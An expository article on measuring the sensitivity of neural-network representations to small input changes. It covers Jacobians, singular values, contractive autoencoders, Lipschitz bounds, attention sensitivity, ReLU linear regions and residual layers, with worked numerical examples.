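# How Neural Network Representations Respond to Small Changes in Input

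## What does it mean for a representation to be sensitive to its input?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Along the way, it computes intermediate vectors of numbers called activations. The network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector that layer computes for it. A small change to the input usually moves the representation, and the representation's sensitivity is how far it moves per unit of change in the input. Some small changes move it far, but many hardly move it at all. Which changes have a large effect depends on what the network has learned, and this is the main reason researchers measure sensitivity.

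In the simplest networks, the first layer takes the input x, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. A typical layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and passes each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function. Each output is the activation of one unit, or neuron. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, write the representation at depth n as the first n layers applied in turn to x. Training adjusts the weights, but they stay fixed afterward, so the representation at a chosen layer is an ordinary function of the input, h(x), with derivatives like any other.

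### The Jacobian and its singular values

Let δ be a small change to the input, a perturbation. If h is differentiable at x, then

h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + Jδ.

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each activation and one column for each input coordinate. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which activation i changes when input coordinate j increases and the others stay fixed. The error of the approximation shrinks faster than δ, so Jδ accurately approximates the change in the activations when δ is small enough. J generally differs from one input to the next.

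A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the Jacobian for a layer of 512 units has about 1.6 million entries, too many to interpret one at a time. The singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in input space, each with a singular value σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. A small step of length ε along vᵢ moves the representation a distance of about σᵢε, and steps along different vᵢ move it in perpendicular directions. A tiny ball of inputs around x therefore becomes a tiny ellipsoid of activations, stretched most along the direction that v₁ maps to. The same distances can be computed from the matrix JᵀJ, known as the pullback metric, since a small input change δ moves the representation by a squared distance of approximately δᵀJᵀJδ.

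A layer does not respond at first order to input changes along a direction whose singular value is zero. Such directions must exist wherever inputs outnumber units. For example, a layer of 512 units that receives a 784-pixel image has at least 272 of them at every input. Trained networks respond to far fewer directions than this limit allows. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, typically only 10 to 15 singular values at the last hidden layer were clearly above zero.

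Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, compared 26 pretrained image networks on how evenly their sensitivity spreads over directions. Their measure is (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ², which equals k when k singular values σᵢ are equal and the rest are zero, and falls towards 1 when a single direction dominates. On noise images, it averaged about 31 for the same architectures with random weights and about 18 after training, and it fell in all 26 networks. Networks with more evenly spread sensitivity were also better at matching images by which shape was in which position (a correlation of 0.69). Statistics of how the representations of many images spread out in activation space had almost no correlation with performance on this task. Chung and Kim warn against treating the measure as a general score of quality, and a correlation across 26 networks with different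 training methods is weak evidence about causes. But it does suggest that sensitivity provides information that the distribution of activations does not. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani make the more general point that two representations can align well in activation space and still respond differently to small perturbations.

### A unit that compares two numbers

A single unit with two inputs shows most of this on a small scale. Take

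h = tanh(10(x₁ − x₂)).

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. The derivative of h is 10(1 − h²) with respect to x₁ and −10(1 − h²) with respect to x₂. Because there is only one activation, the Jacobian has a single row, which is the gradient. Its only singular value is the gradient's length, 10√2(1 − h²).

| x₁ − x₂ | h | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
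| 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.003 |

When the inputs are equal, raising x₁ by 0.01 takes h from 0 to about 0.1, and lowering x₂ by 0.01 at the same time takes it to about 0.2. Raising both inputs by 0.01, or even by 100, leaves h unchanged. When the inputs differ by 0.5, the gradient points in the same direction but is about 5,500 times shorter, because the unit has saturated, meaning it is on the flat part of its curve.

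These gradients can be used to work out what the unit does without seeing its formula. The two derivatives are equal and opposite at every input, so h depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂. The gradient is largest where the inputs are equal and shrinks on both sides, so the unit switches at equality. It therefore compares its two inputs, and its output shows which is larger but, outside a narrow band around equality, almost nothing about how much larger. A single measurement at x₁ = x₂ would not be enough to establish this, because the linear unit 10x₁ − 10x₂ has exactly the same gradient there, and only measurements further from equality distinguish the two units.

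The unit fails to respond in two different ways here. Shifting both inputs by the same amount leaves h unchanged, whatever the inputs and the size of the shift. This is an invariance, meaning that a given change of input leaves the representation the same, or nearly so. At a difference of 0.5, h also barely reacts to a small change in x₁ alone, but this is only low sensitivity around that input, since lowering x₁ by 0.6 takes h from 0.9999 to −0.76. Sensitivity is a number defined at a particular input for very small changes around it, whereas invariance concerns a kind of change, which may be large. For example, rotating a photograph by 30 degrees changes many pixels by a large amount, and the derivatives at the upright photograph do not determine whether a representation is invariant to the rotation.

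If we add a second unit that computes 0.1(x₁ + x₂), the layer has two activations. At x₁ = x₂, its singular values are 14.1, for moving the inputs apart, and 0.14, for shifting both equally. The layer is no longer invariant to a common shift, but here it is a hundred times less sensitive to one than to a change in the difference. At x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, it is more sensitive to a common shift, because the comparing unit has saturated and the summing unit has not. Any claim about which changes a layer is most sensitive to should therefore specify the inputs. The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in activation to change in input over all inputs, does not depend on the choice of input, but it describes only the worst case.

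The example also shows where the linear approximation fails. Starting from x₁ = x₂, the gradient predicts that a step of 0.1 in x₁ will take h to 1.0, but the true value is 0.76. For a step of 0.5 it predicts 5, which tanh can never reach. For a whole network, the range over which the approximation holds has to be measured. *Neural Expansion* measured it along the singular directions of a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The approximation counted as holding while the predicted and true values had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, a measure that compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. With random weights, the range was 0.2 to 0.4 in every direction. After training, it was about 0.4 along the most sensitive directions and about 1.2 along the least sensitive. Some of that increase is probably an effect of the test, because along a direction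 with a tiny singular value the approximation predicts almost no change, and the similarity stays high as long as the true values barely change. The paper is also unclear about whether the comparison was made at the last hidden layer or at the class scores, so the figures are best taken as rough.

### Contractive autoencoders

Interest in shaping a hidden layer's Jacobian directly goes back to work on autoencoders in 2011. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input into a hidden representation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from it. In *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) hypothesized that a good representation of a likely input should stay stable under tiny perturbations of that input. They added a penalty to the usual reconstruction error equal to the sum of the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian,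 which is also the sum of its squared singular values.

The penalty alone would make the encoder's output constant and therefore useless. The reconstruction term counteracts this, because a decoder cannot produce different outputs for two neighbouring training examples if their representations coincide. The encoder therefore stays sensitive along directions in which the training data vary, such as a shift or a rotation of an object in an image, and contracts in nearly all others. On this account, the number of large singular values at an input suggests how many independent ways the data vary around it. Rifai, Bengio and colleagues (2012), in *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders*, later treated each singular value as a measure of how much variation in its direction is plausible.

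Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, the conference version of the work, give a formula for the penalty when the units use the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each unit contributes (h(1 − h))² times the squared length of its weight vector, where h is the unit's output. An encoder can therefore lower its sensitivity by shrinking its weights or by saturating its units, which means pushing them onto the flat ends of the curve, where the comparing unit above is at a difference of 0.5. On MNIST, the contractive encoder had about 86% of its units saturated on an average example, against 50% for a plain autoencoder, and the average size of its Jacobian was 24 times smaller. A denoising autoencoder, trained to rebuild clean inputs from copies with Gaussian noise added, came close to the same small Jacobian with only 18% of its units saturated, so saturation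 is not the only way to lower sensitivity.

The contractive encoder was explicitly designed to be stable under tiny changes in its input. Classifiers initialised with its weights had an error rate of 1.14% on MNIST, compared with 1.78% for those initialised with the plain encoder's weights. A follow-up, *Higher Order Contractive auto-encoder* (2011), also penalised second derivatives to extend the stability further from each training example.

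The 2011 interpretation of singular values does not apply to every network. In the autoencoder, large singular values mark the directions of variation in the data because the network has to reconstruct its input. A classifier does not have to do this, and *Neural Expansion* interprets its few sensitive directions as the ones that shape the boundaries between classes. Chung and Kim argue that each training objective constrains only some parts of the Jacobian.

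### Tokens, features and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. It then keeps a running vector at each position in the text, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this description standard. The representation of a token at some layer usually means the residual stream at that token's position after that layer. Text can't change by an infinitesimal amount, because replacing one token with another makes the embedding jump. Derivatives are therefore available only with respect to the embeddings, and measuring the effect of a real edit requires running the model twice and comparing the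 activations.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a passage being in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had difficulty finding a stricter definition, but tentatively favored defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. Many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that the activations are a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

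A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Some of the features' directions must then overlap, so a change in one feature also changes the readings of others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. Increasing one feature by 1 lowers a direct reading of each of the other two by 0.5, although neither has changed. A nonlinear readout that sets negative values to zero removes this interference when only one feature is present. When all three are equally strong, they cancel, and the activations are the same as if none were present.

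A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It computes a list z of feature strengths from the activations h and rebuilds h from it, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives the usual form:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here f is a nonlinear function, and z has many more entries than h, but training keeps only a few entries of z active at a time. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature. The two kinds of autoencoder differ in what has to be sparse or stable. An SAE takes another network's activations as its input and, in this form, has no penalty on its Jacobian. There is also reason for some caution about the features it finds. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

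### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Studies of sensitivity examine how a change in the input affects the activations, how it affects the output, or how a change made directly to the activations affects later layers. All three involve a Jacobian, and people often quote results about one as results about another.

The question about activations concerns J itself and is the main subject here. The question about output is the one behind saliency maps, which shade each pixel by how strongly a class score responds to it. If the class scores are a matrix W times the last hidden layer, their Jacobian is W times J. When the input reaches the output only through the hidden layer, a perturbation that doesn't change that layer can't change the scores. The converse fails because the layer can change a lot in a direction that W maps to zero. *Neural Expansion* proves that, for a classifier with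 the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most √2 σ₁ times the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. For a given W, a small σ₁ therefore keeps this gradient small, but a large σ₁ doesn't necessarily make it large. Denoising autoencoders are trained to make the reconstruction stable, but Rifai and colleagues pointed out that the decoder may provide part of that stability, so the hidden layer may be more sensitive than the output suggests.

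*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies changes made directly to activations, with the input left unchanged. It adds a small step to a 256-number summary vector inside a model of particle-physics data and uses the Jacobian J of a later output stage to predict the effect. Averaging JᵀJ over 8,000 events ranks the directions of activation space by how much they affect that stage's output. A step in activation space may lead to activations that no input would produce.

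The answers can differ widely even for the comparing unit. Suppose a later unit computes 100h. Its derivative with respect to h is 100, so changing h directly has a large effect on its output. But at x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, its gradient with respect to the two inputs has a length of only 0.26.

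## How is the smoothness of the map from input to activation measured?

Researchers measure smoothness in several ways, and their results for the same network can differ by many orders of magnitude. A measure may apply to one input or a whole region of inputs. It may describe the effect of changing the input in a typical direction or in the direction that changes the activation most. Some methods give a lower bound on sensitivity and others an upper bound, so readers need to know the method to interpret a sensitivity figure.

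Most of the methods avoid building the full Jacobian J. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients during training, can multiply J by an input direction δ to give Jδ, or multiply its transpose by a vector v over the activations to give Jᵀv. Each product takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Building all of J for a layer of 512 units takes 512 products with Jᵀ, one per row, and must be repeated for each new input.

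### Average sensitivity

The squared Frobenius norm of J is the quantity that the contractive autoencoders of 2011 penalised:

‖J‖²_F = Σ J²ᵢⱼ = Σ σᵢ².

The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J measures average sensitivity. If an input with d coordinates moves a small distance ε in a uniformly random direction, the squared distance that the representation moves is ε²‖J‖²_F / d on average. The norm has a simple formula for the single-layer encoders of 2011, but it must be estimated for deep networks.

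To get one, draw a vector v with one standard Gaussian entry per unit, compute Jᵀv, and square its length. The entries of v are independent with variance 1, so the cross terms average to zero and

E‖Jᵀv‖² = E[vᵀJJᵀv] = trace(JJᵀ) = ‖J‖²_F.

The average of n draws has a relative error of about √(2/n) when one singular value dominates, and less when many singular values are similar in size. With a hundred draws, the typical error is about 14% or less.

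Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, used random projections of this kind during training to penalise the Jacobian of the class scores, rather than that of a hidden layer. They drew vectors of unit length, so the result must be multiplied by the number of outputs. Their algorithm includes this factor, but one of their printed formulas omits it. One random vector per image was enough because the errors largely cancel over a batch of 100 images. Training took about 1.3 times as long with the penalty, and about twice as long in the slowest case. On MNIST, the penalty cut the Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1 while test accuracy stayed at about 99%, so equally accurate networks can differ thirtyfold in this measure.

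A Jacobian whose only nonzero singular value is 10 has the same Frobenius norm as one with a hundred singular values of 1, but its worst-case sensitivity is ten times larger.

### The most sensitive direction

Power iteration finds the largest singular value of J, σ₁, and its input direction. It starts with a random unit vector v in input space. Each round computes Jv and scales it to unit length to get u, then computes Jᵀu and scales that to unit length to get a new v. Apart from the rescaling, a round multiplies the part of v along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ², so the part along the most sensitive direction outgrows the rest. The length of Jv is the estimate of σ₁. It can't exceed the true value, so stopping early gives an underestimate.

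Convergence depends on the gap between the two largest singular values. If σ₂ is 90% of σ₁, ten rounds shrink the component along the second direction, relative to the component along the first, to 12% of its starting value. When σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal, the estimate of σ₁ settles long before the direction does, so the estimated direction is less reliable.

In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) ran power iteration on the Jacobian of a vision transformer's output at every CIFAR-100 test image. A vision transformer treats patches of an image as tokens. The same procedure works for a hidden layer, but it finds only the input direction that changes the activation most, and real inputs may never vary along that direction.

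### The number of sensitive directions

An effective rank estimates how many directions J responds to substantially. Several formulas go by similar names. All of them return k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, but they can disagree widely otherwise. Suppose that one singular value is 10 and ninety are 1:

| Formula | Result |
|---|---|
| Exponential of the entropy of σᵢ / Σσᵢ | 79 |
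| (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ² | 53 |
| (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 3.6 |
| Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.9 |

Chung and Kim used the formula that gives 53. Formulas built on plain singular values weight the many weak directions much more heavily than formulas built on squares. They also take more computation, since they require every singular value and hence the full Jacobian. The last formula requires only the Frobenius norm and σ₁. None of the four depends on overall scale, so a layer that hardly responds to anything can have the same effective rank as a layer that responds strongly.

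### The pullback metric

The pullback metric, G = JᵀJ, measures a small input change δ by how far it moves the representation, with squared length δᵀGδ. Its eigenvectors are the singular directions in input space and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. For the two-unit layer discussed earlier, which compares its inputs with one unit and sums them with the other, the metric at x₁ = x₂ is

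G = [100.01, −99.99; −99.99, 100.01].

Raising both inputs by 0.01 gives a squared length of 0.000004, so the activation moves by 0.002. Raising one input and lowering the other by 0.01 gives a squared length of 0.04, so the activation moves by 0.2.

The metric also gives a length to any path through input space. To estimate it, one divides the path into small steps, runs the network at each point, and adds up the distances between successive representations. For example, if x₁ − x₂ increases steadily from −0.5 to 0.5, the activation of the comparing unit alone travels a distance of 2, with 76% of that in the middle fifth of the path. The distances for individual steps show where along a gradual change a layer responds, which the distance between the two endpoints does not.

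Writing G out is rarely practical. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, G would have about 23 billion entries. Computing Jδ and then Jᵀ(Jδ) gives the product of G with any one direction δ without storing G. A metric normally gives every nonzero change a positive length, but G is degenerate because it gives zero length to changes the layer does not respond to. G also has no information about which activations change. Rotating the activation space leaves G unchanged, which helps when comparing two networks whose units have no common order.

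### Finite differences

The simplest measurement needs no derivatives. Run the network on x and on x + δ, and compute

‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ / ‖δ‖.

A finite difference takes two runs of the network and works for changes of any size, including edits to text. It measures the response only in the chosen direction, and the result depends on the step size. For the comparing unit at x₁ = x₂, where the true derivative with respect to x₁ is 10, a step of 0.1 gives 7.6 and a step of 0.01 gives 9.97.

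Smaller steps are more accurate only up to a point, because computers round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the relative rounding error is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If an activation and its derivative are both near 1, a step of 10⁻⁶ can leave an error of about 12%, before counting the rounding inside the network. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.001 to an input of 1 in this format leaves the input unchanged, so the measured sensitivity is zero. An apparently flat region should therefore be measured again in higher precision before it is interpreted.

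### Searching a neighbourhood

The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in activation to change in input within some region, such as a small ball around x. For a differentiable map on a convex region, it equals the supremum of σ₁ over the region. The largest σ₁ among sampled points is therefore a lower bound on the constant, as is the ratio measured between any two points in the region. The true constant may be much higher if the steep places are rare.

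Searching for the pair of nearby inputs with the largest ratio works better than sampling pairs blindly. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) does this with gradient ascent, using the ratio of output change to input change in a generative model trained to trace lines. Across 30 held-out trajectories at each problem length, the largest ratio rose with length, then levelled off at around 400, with an overall maximum of 580. The levelling off supports the paper's assumption that the constant stays bounded, but the paper notes that these values are not certified upper bounds, and a stronger search could find larger ones.

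Another method, CLEVER, tries to extrapolate beyond the sample. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that CLEVER collects gradient lengths at random points in a ball, fits them with a distribution that has a finite upper end, and uses that end as the estimate. The estimate may be above or below the true value, so it isn't a bound.

### Multiplying layer norms

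Guaranteeing a limit on how far an activation can move requires an upper bound on how much the network can stretch distances between inputs. The largest factor by which a map can stretch distances is its Lipschitz constant. If one map stretches distances at most a-fold and the next at most b-fold, the two in sequence stretch them at most ab-fold. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which power iteration finds from the weights without any data. Luo and colleagues list the constants of common nonlinear functions. The constant is 1 for tanh and for the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, 1/4 for the sigmoid, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The product of the constants of all the linear layers and nonlinear functions is an upper bound for the whole network, and calculating it takes very little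 computation.

The trouble is that the product assumes the worst direction of each layer feeds into the worst direction of the next. Take

W₁ = diag(3, 1/3), then a ReLU, then W₂ = diag(1/3, 3).

Each matrix has a largest singular value of 3, so the bound is 9. But the first layer triples x₁ and divides x₂ by three, and the second does the reverse. Scaling by a positive number gives the same result before or after a ReLU, so the network computes (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)), and its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Stacking ten copies keeps the constant at 1 but raises the bound to about 3.5 billion.

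The bound can be even larger for modern architectures. A residual block adds a computed part to its input, so its bound is 1 plus the bound of that part. If the added part has a bound of 1, each block has a bound of 2, and 48 blocks have a combined bound of 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. Normalisation layers divide by the spread of the activations, and *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that their constant is finite only because a small number ε is added in the denominator. With the common choice of ε = 10⁻⁵ inside the square root, one normalisation layer can multiply the bound by about 316.

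*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how loose these bounds can be in practice, even without normalisation layers. A transformer with 145 million parameters and an enforced bound below 10 predicted internet text with 21% accuracy. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴. A bound that large is correct, but it is practically useless for estimating how far the activations actually move.

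### Tighter upper bounds

Luo and colleagues describe SeqLip, a method of Virmaux and Scaman that corrects the product bound for how well each layer's most stretched output direction lines up with the next layer's most sensitive input direction. If these directions were independent and random in a wide network, the correction would divide the bound by about π at each junction between layers, or by about 30,000 over ten layers. In trained networks the directions are not independent, so the actual reduction varies.

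Another remedy is to bound the slope only within a small ball around x, where one can compute the range of each unit's input. A ReLU unit whose input stays positive throughout the ball has slope 1, and one whose input stays negative has slope 0, so only the other units' slopes remain uncertain. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) carries these ranges from layer to layer, along with a matrix that records how successive layers interact, and uses both to tighten the bound.

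Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all networks. LipMIP, an exact method for ReLU networks, treats the task as an optimisation problem with on-off variables, and the computation it needs grows quickly with network size.

### Why attention has no global constant

Language models need separate treatment because they use attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, attention computes a dot-product score with every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the token vectors after a linear map. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large.

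Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. If the score between tokens xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢxⱼ, a token at zero has a score of zero with every token, so it weights them all equally and outputs their average. When that token moves slightly, its weights shift towards the tokens on one side, and its output changes more if the tokens are further apart. At zero, the derivative of the token's output with respect to its own value is the variance of the tokens plus 1/N, where N is the number of tokens.

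With three tokens at 0, s and −s, this derivative is 2s²/3 + 1/3. It equals 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10, and 6,667 when s = 100, so no constant bounds it for every s. Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative that scores tokens by distance and ties some of the weights, and proved that it has a finite constant for any fixed number of tokens.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, note that normalisation in a real transformer keeps every token entering attention within a radius R that depends only on the model's parameters. For n tokens within that radius, they proved a bound on σ₁ that grows as √n, and showed that the worst inputs do reach this growth rate unless n is very large. They then measured σ₁ for attention layers in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models. It grew only as about n^(1/4) on ordinary text, but as √n on inputs constructed to make it large.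 Going from 100 to 1,600 tokens would therefore double the sensitivity for ordinary text and quadruple it in the worst case.

### Attention bounds since 2025

The bound of Castin and colleagues depends on the weights, the radius and the number of tokens, but not on where the attention goes. Yudin and colleagues put the attention pattern into the formula. For one attention head, with attention weights P, token matrix X, score matrix A and value matrix V, their bound on σ₁ is

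‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ mᵢ),

where the norms are largest singular values and mᵢ is the sensitivity of the softmax for token i. They show that mᵢ is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights that token i assigns. This is zero when one token receives all the weight, 1/N when all receive the same, and 1/2 at its highest, when two tokens share everything equally. A head that is torn between two tokens can therefore react strongly to a small change, and a head that has settled on one token cannot react much through its weights.

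In the worst case, this bound grows faster than √n, where n is the number of tokens. But on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 196 tokens each, it was tighter than the earlier bounds across the heads and layers of a large vision transformer. The bound holds at one input and extends to nearby inputs only as far as the attention pattern stays similar. Yudin and colleagues also derived a version for all inputs within a radius R, ‖V‖√n(1 + 2R²‖A‖), which is tighter than Castin and colleagues' bound by a factor of at most about 1.7.

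The value of 1/2 for the softmax corrects the value of 1 used in much of the earlier work. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that 1/2 holds for every p-norm, a family of ways to measure length that includes ordinary Euclidean length. The paper also reports ratios of up to 0.4999 on attention scores in GPT-2, so real models can come very close to the limit.

*Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (2026) treats changes to the attending token separately from changes to the tokens it attends to. If only the attending token changes and the others stay within radius R, the constant is at most R² times the norms of the weight matrices. This agrees with the three-token example, where the variance could not exceed s². When the other tokens change, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with R. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026)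 removes the dependence on sequence length, but only for a modified attention that balances the weights each token gives and receives, and the result does not carry over to standard models.

Modifications to attention can also raise sensitivity. Differential attention subtracts one attention map from another, A₁ − λA₂, to cancel irrelevant context. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the two maps have equally long gradients and λ is 0.8, the gradient of the difference is 0.2 times as long as that of A₁ when the two gradients point in the same direction, and 1.8 times as long when they point in opposite directions. In the paper's experiments, the gradients were often opposed, and estimates of the local Lipschitz constant were higher than for standard attention.

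For standard attention at a known input, the bound of Yudin and colleagues is the most informative of these. But it covers only one layer, and multiplying such bounds over dozens of layers produces the looseness described above. Power iteration on the Jacobian takes less computation and gives a much more accurate estimate of how far a deep representation moves at a given input.

### Linear regions in ReLU networks

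In a network whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU, every unit is either active or inactive at a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and its Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices with the rows of the inactive units set to zero. A linear region is a set of inputs for which the same units are active. The Jacobian is constant inside each region and can jump at its borders.

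N units have 2^N combinations of on and off, but most of them cannot occur. For example, ten units in one layer with two inputs correspond to ten lines in a plane. These lines divide the plane into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 1,024 combinations can occur. Large networks still have far too many regions to list, so researchers often count only those crossed along a path through the input space.

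One can count the regions along a straight path exactly. Within a region, the input to each unit changes at a constant rate along the path, so one can calculate where each would reach zero. The first of these points is the next border. The calculation is then repeated from just past that border with the updated pattern. This takes roughly one run of the network and one directional derivative per region. Checking the pattern at many points along the path and counting the changes is quicker, but it misses any region that falls between two points.

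For the network built from W₁ and W₂ above, the path from (1, 2) to (−2, −1) passes through three regions. The first unit switches off a third of the way along, and the second after two thirds. The Jacobian is the identity matrix in the first region, has zeros in its first row in the second, and is all zeros in the third.

A high count means the map has many kinks, but the kinks may be slight. A border where a unit with tiny outgoing weights switches off counts as much as one where the Jacobian J changes completely. Recording the change in J at each crossing as well shows how large each kink is. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU have no linear regions, so the corresponding measure is how fast J changes along the path.

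### When the derivative at one point misleads

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that derivatives can change quickly between nearby inputs. It studied saliency maps for 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network classified correctly. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, did not change the predicted class, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for plain gradients and for two more elaborate methods. Perturbations found by search changed the maps more, and could move a map's focus from a truck to a cloud above it.

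The explanation lies in the second derivatives. For a score S with matrix of second derivatives H,

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ.

If the score's Hessian H is large, a small step in the input can change the gradient a lot even where the score barely changes. In a ReLU network, H is zero inside each linear region, and the gradient changes only when the input crosses into another region. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore had to replace the ReLU with a smooth version to search for perturbations that change the gradient a lot. The perturbed images they found also worked on the original network.

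They say that the gradients were correct at both inputs. The mistake is to read a gradient at one photograph as a description of all photographs that look the same. This result may not extend to hidden layers, because the experiment concerned class scores and tested the ranking of individual pixels, which can be reshuffled while the overall size of the gradient stays about the same. An overlap of 30% is also far above the 2% or so expected by chance with roughly 50,000 pixels. The Frobenius norm or σ₁ of a hidden layer may well be steadier than a saliency map, but this has to be checked. Repeating the measurement at several random points around each input would check it and takes little computation.

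### Choices that change the result

Measured sensitivity depends on how the input is scaled. Hoffman and colleagues subtracted the mean from the MNIST pixels and divided by 0.3081 before passing them to the network. If their Frobenius norm of 32.9 refers to these rescaled pixels, the same network has a norm of 107 when pixels run from 0 to 1, and 0.42 when they run from 0 to 255. For language models, a natural unit is the typical distance between the embeddings of two tokens, since a step of length 1 may be much larger relative to that distance in one model than in another.

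The measured smoothness also depends on how length is defined. The ratio of 400 for the line-tracing model uses the largest change in any single coordinate, for both input and output. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.01 is a step of 0.01 by that measure but 0.28 in Euclidean distance, so figures based on the two cannot be compared directly.

Activations have no natural scale either. In a ReLU network, doubling all the activations of a hidden layer and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged for every input but doubles the layer's measured sensitivity. To compare layers or networks, researchers therefore usually divide the change in activation by the length of the activation vector. If the activations share a large constant part, this makes every change look small. Dividing instead by the typical distance between the representations of two unrelated inputs avoids the problem.

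The largest differences come from the choice of direction. Consider again the Jacobian with one singular value of 10 and ninety of 1, and suppose the input is a colour image with 3,072 values. A random step of length ε moves the representation by about 0.25ε, because most of the step lies in directions that do not affect the layer. A step of the same length in the most sensitive direction moves it by 10ε, forty times as far. A test with random noise can therefore make a layer look very stable even if it is highly sensitive in one direction.

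## Does a small difference grow or shrink as it passes through the layers?

A small difference between two inputs passes through one layer after another, and each layer can stretch it, shrink it or turn it in a new direction. Let J₁ be the matrix of derivatives of the first layer's activations with respect to the input, J₂ the matrix for the second layer's activations with respect to the first layer's, and so on. By the chain rule, the Jacobian from the input to layer L is their product:

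J = J_L ⋯ J₂J₁.

In a plain network, each factor is Jₗ = DₗWₗ, where Wₗ is the layer's weight matrix and Dₗ is a diagonal matrix of the nonlinear function's slope at each unit. Because the factors multiply, a slight stretch in every layer can become very large over many layers, though the directions that successive layers stretch most may not line up.

### Residual connections and normalisation

A transformer block computes x + F(x), so its Jacobian is I + R, where I is the identity matrix and R is the Jacobian of F. For two blocks, the product is

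(I + R₂)(I + R₁) = I + R₁ + R₂ + R₂R₁.

The identity term carries a difference forward even if neither block's output changes. A residual block can therefore erase the difference only by producing an output change that cancels it, whereas a plain layer can erase it by giving the same output for both inputs.

Most transformers also normalise the vector that enters each block. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector x by its root mean square S = ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. Leaving out learned scale factors, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give its Jacobian as

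(1/S)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²).

The bracket removes the part of a change that points along x, because making x longer or shorter does not alter the normalised vector. The factor 1/S rescales the rest, so as the norm of the residual stream grows, later blocks respond less to a difference of a given size.

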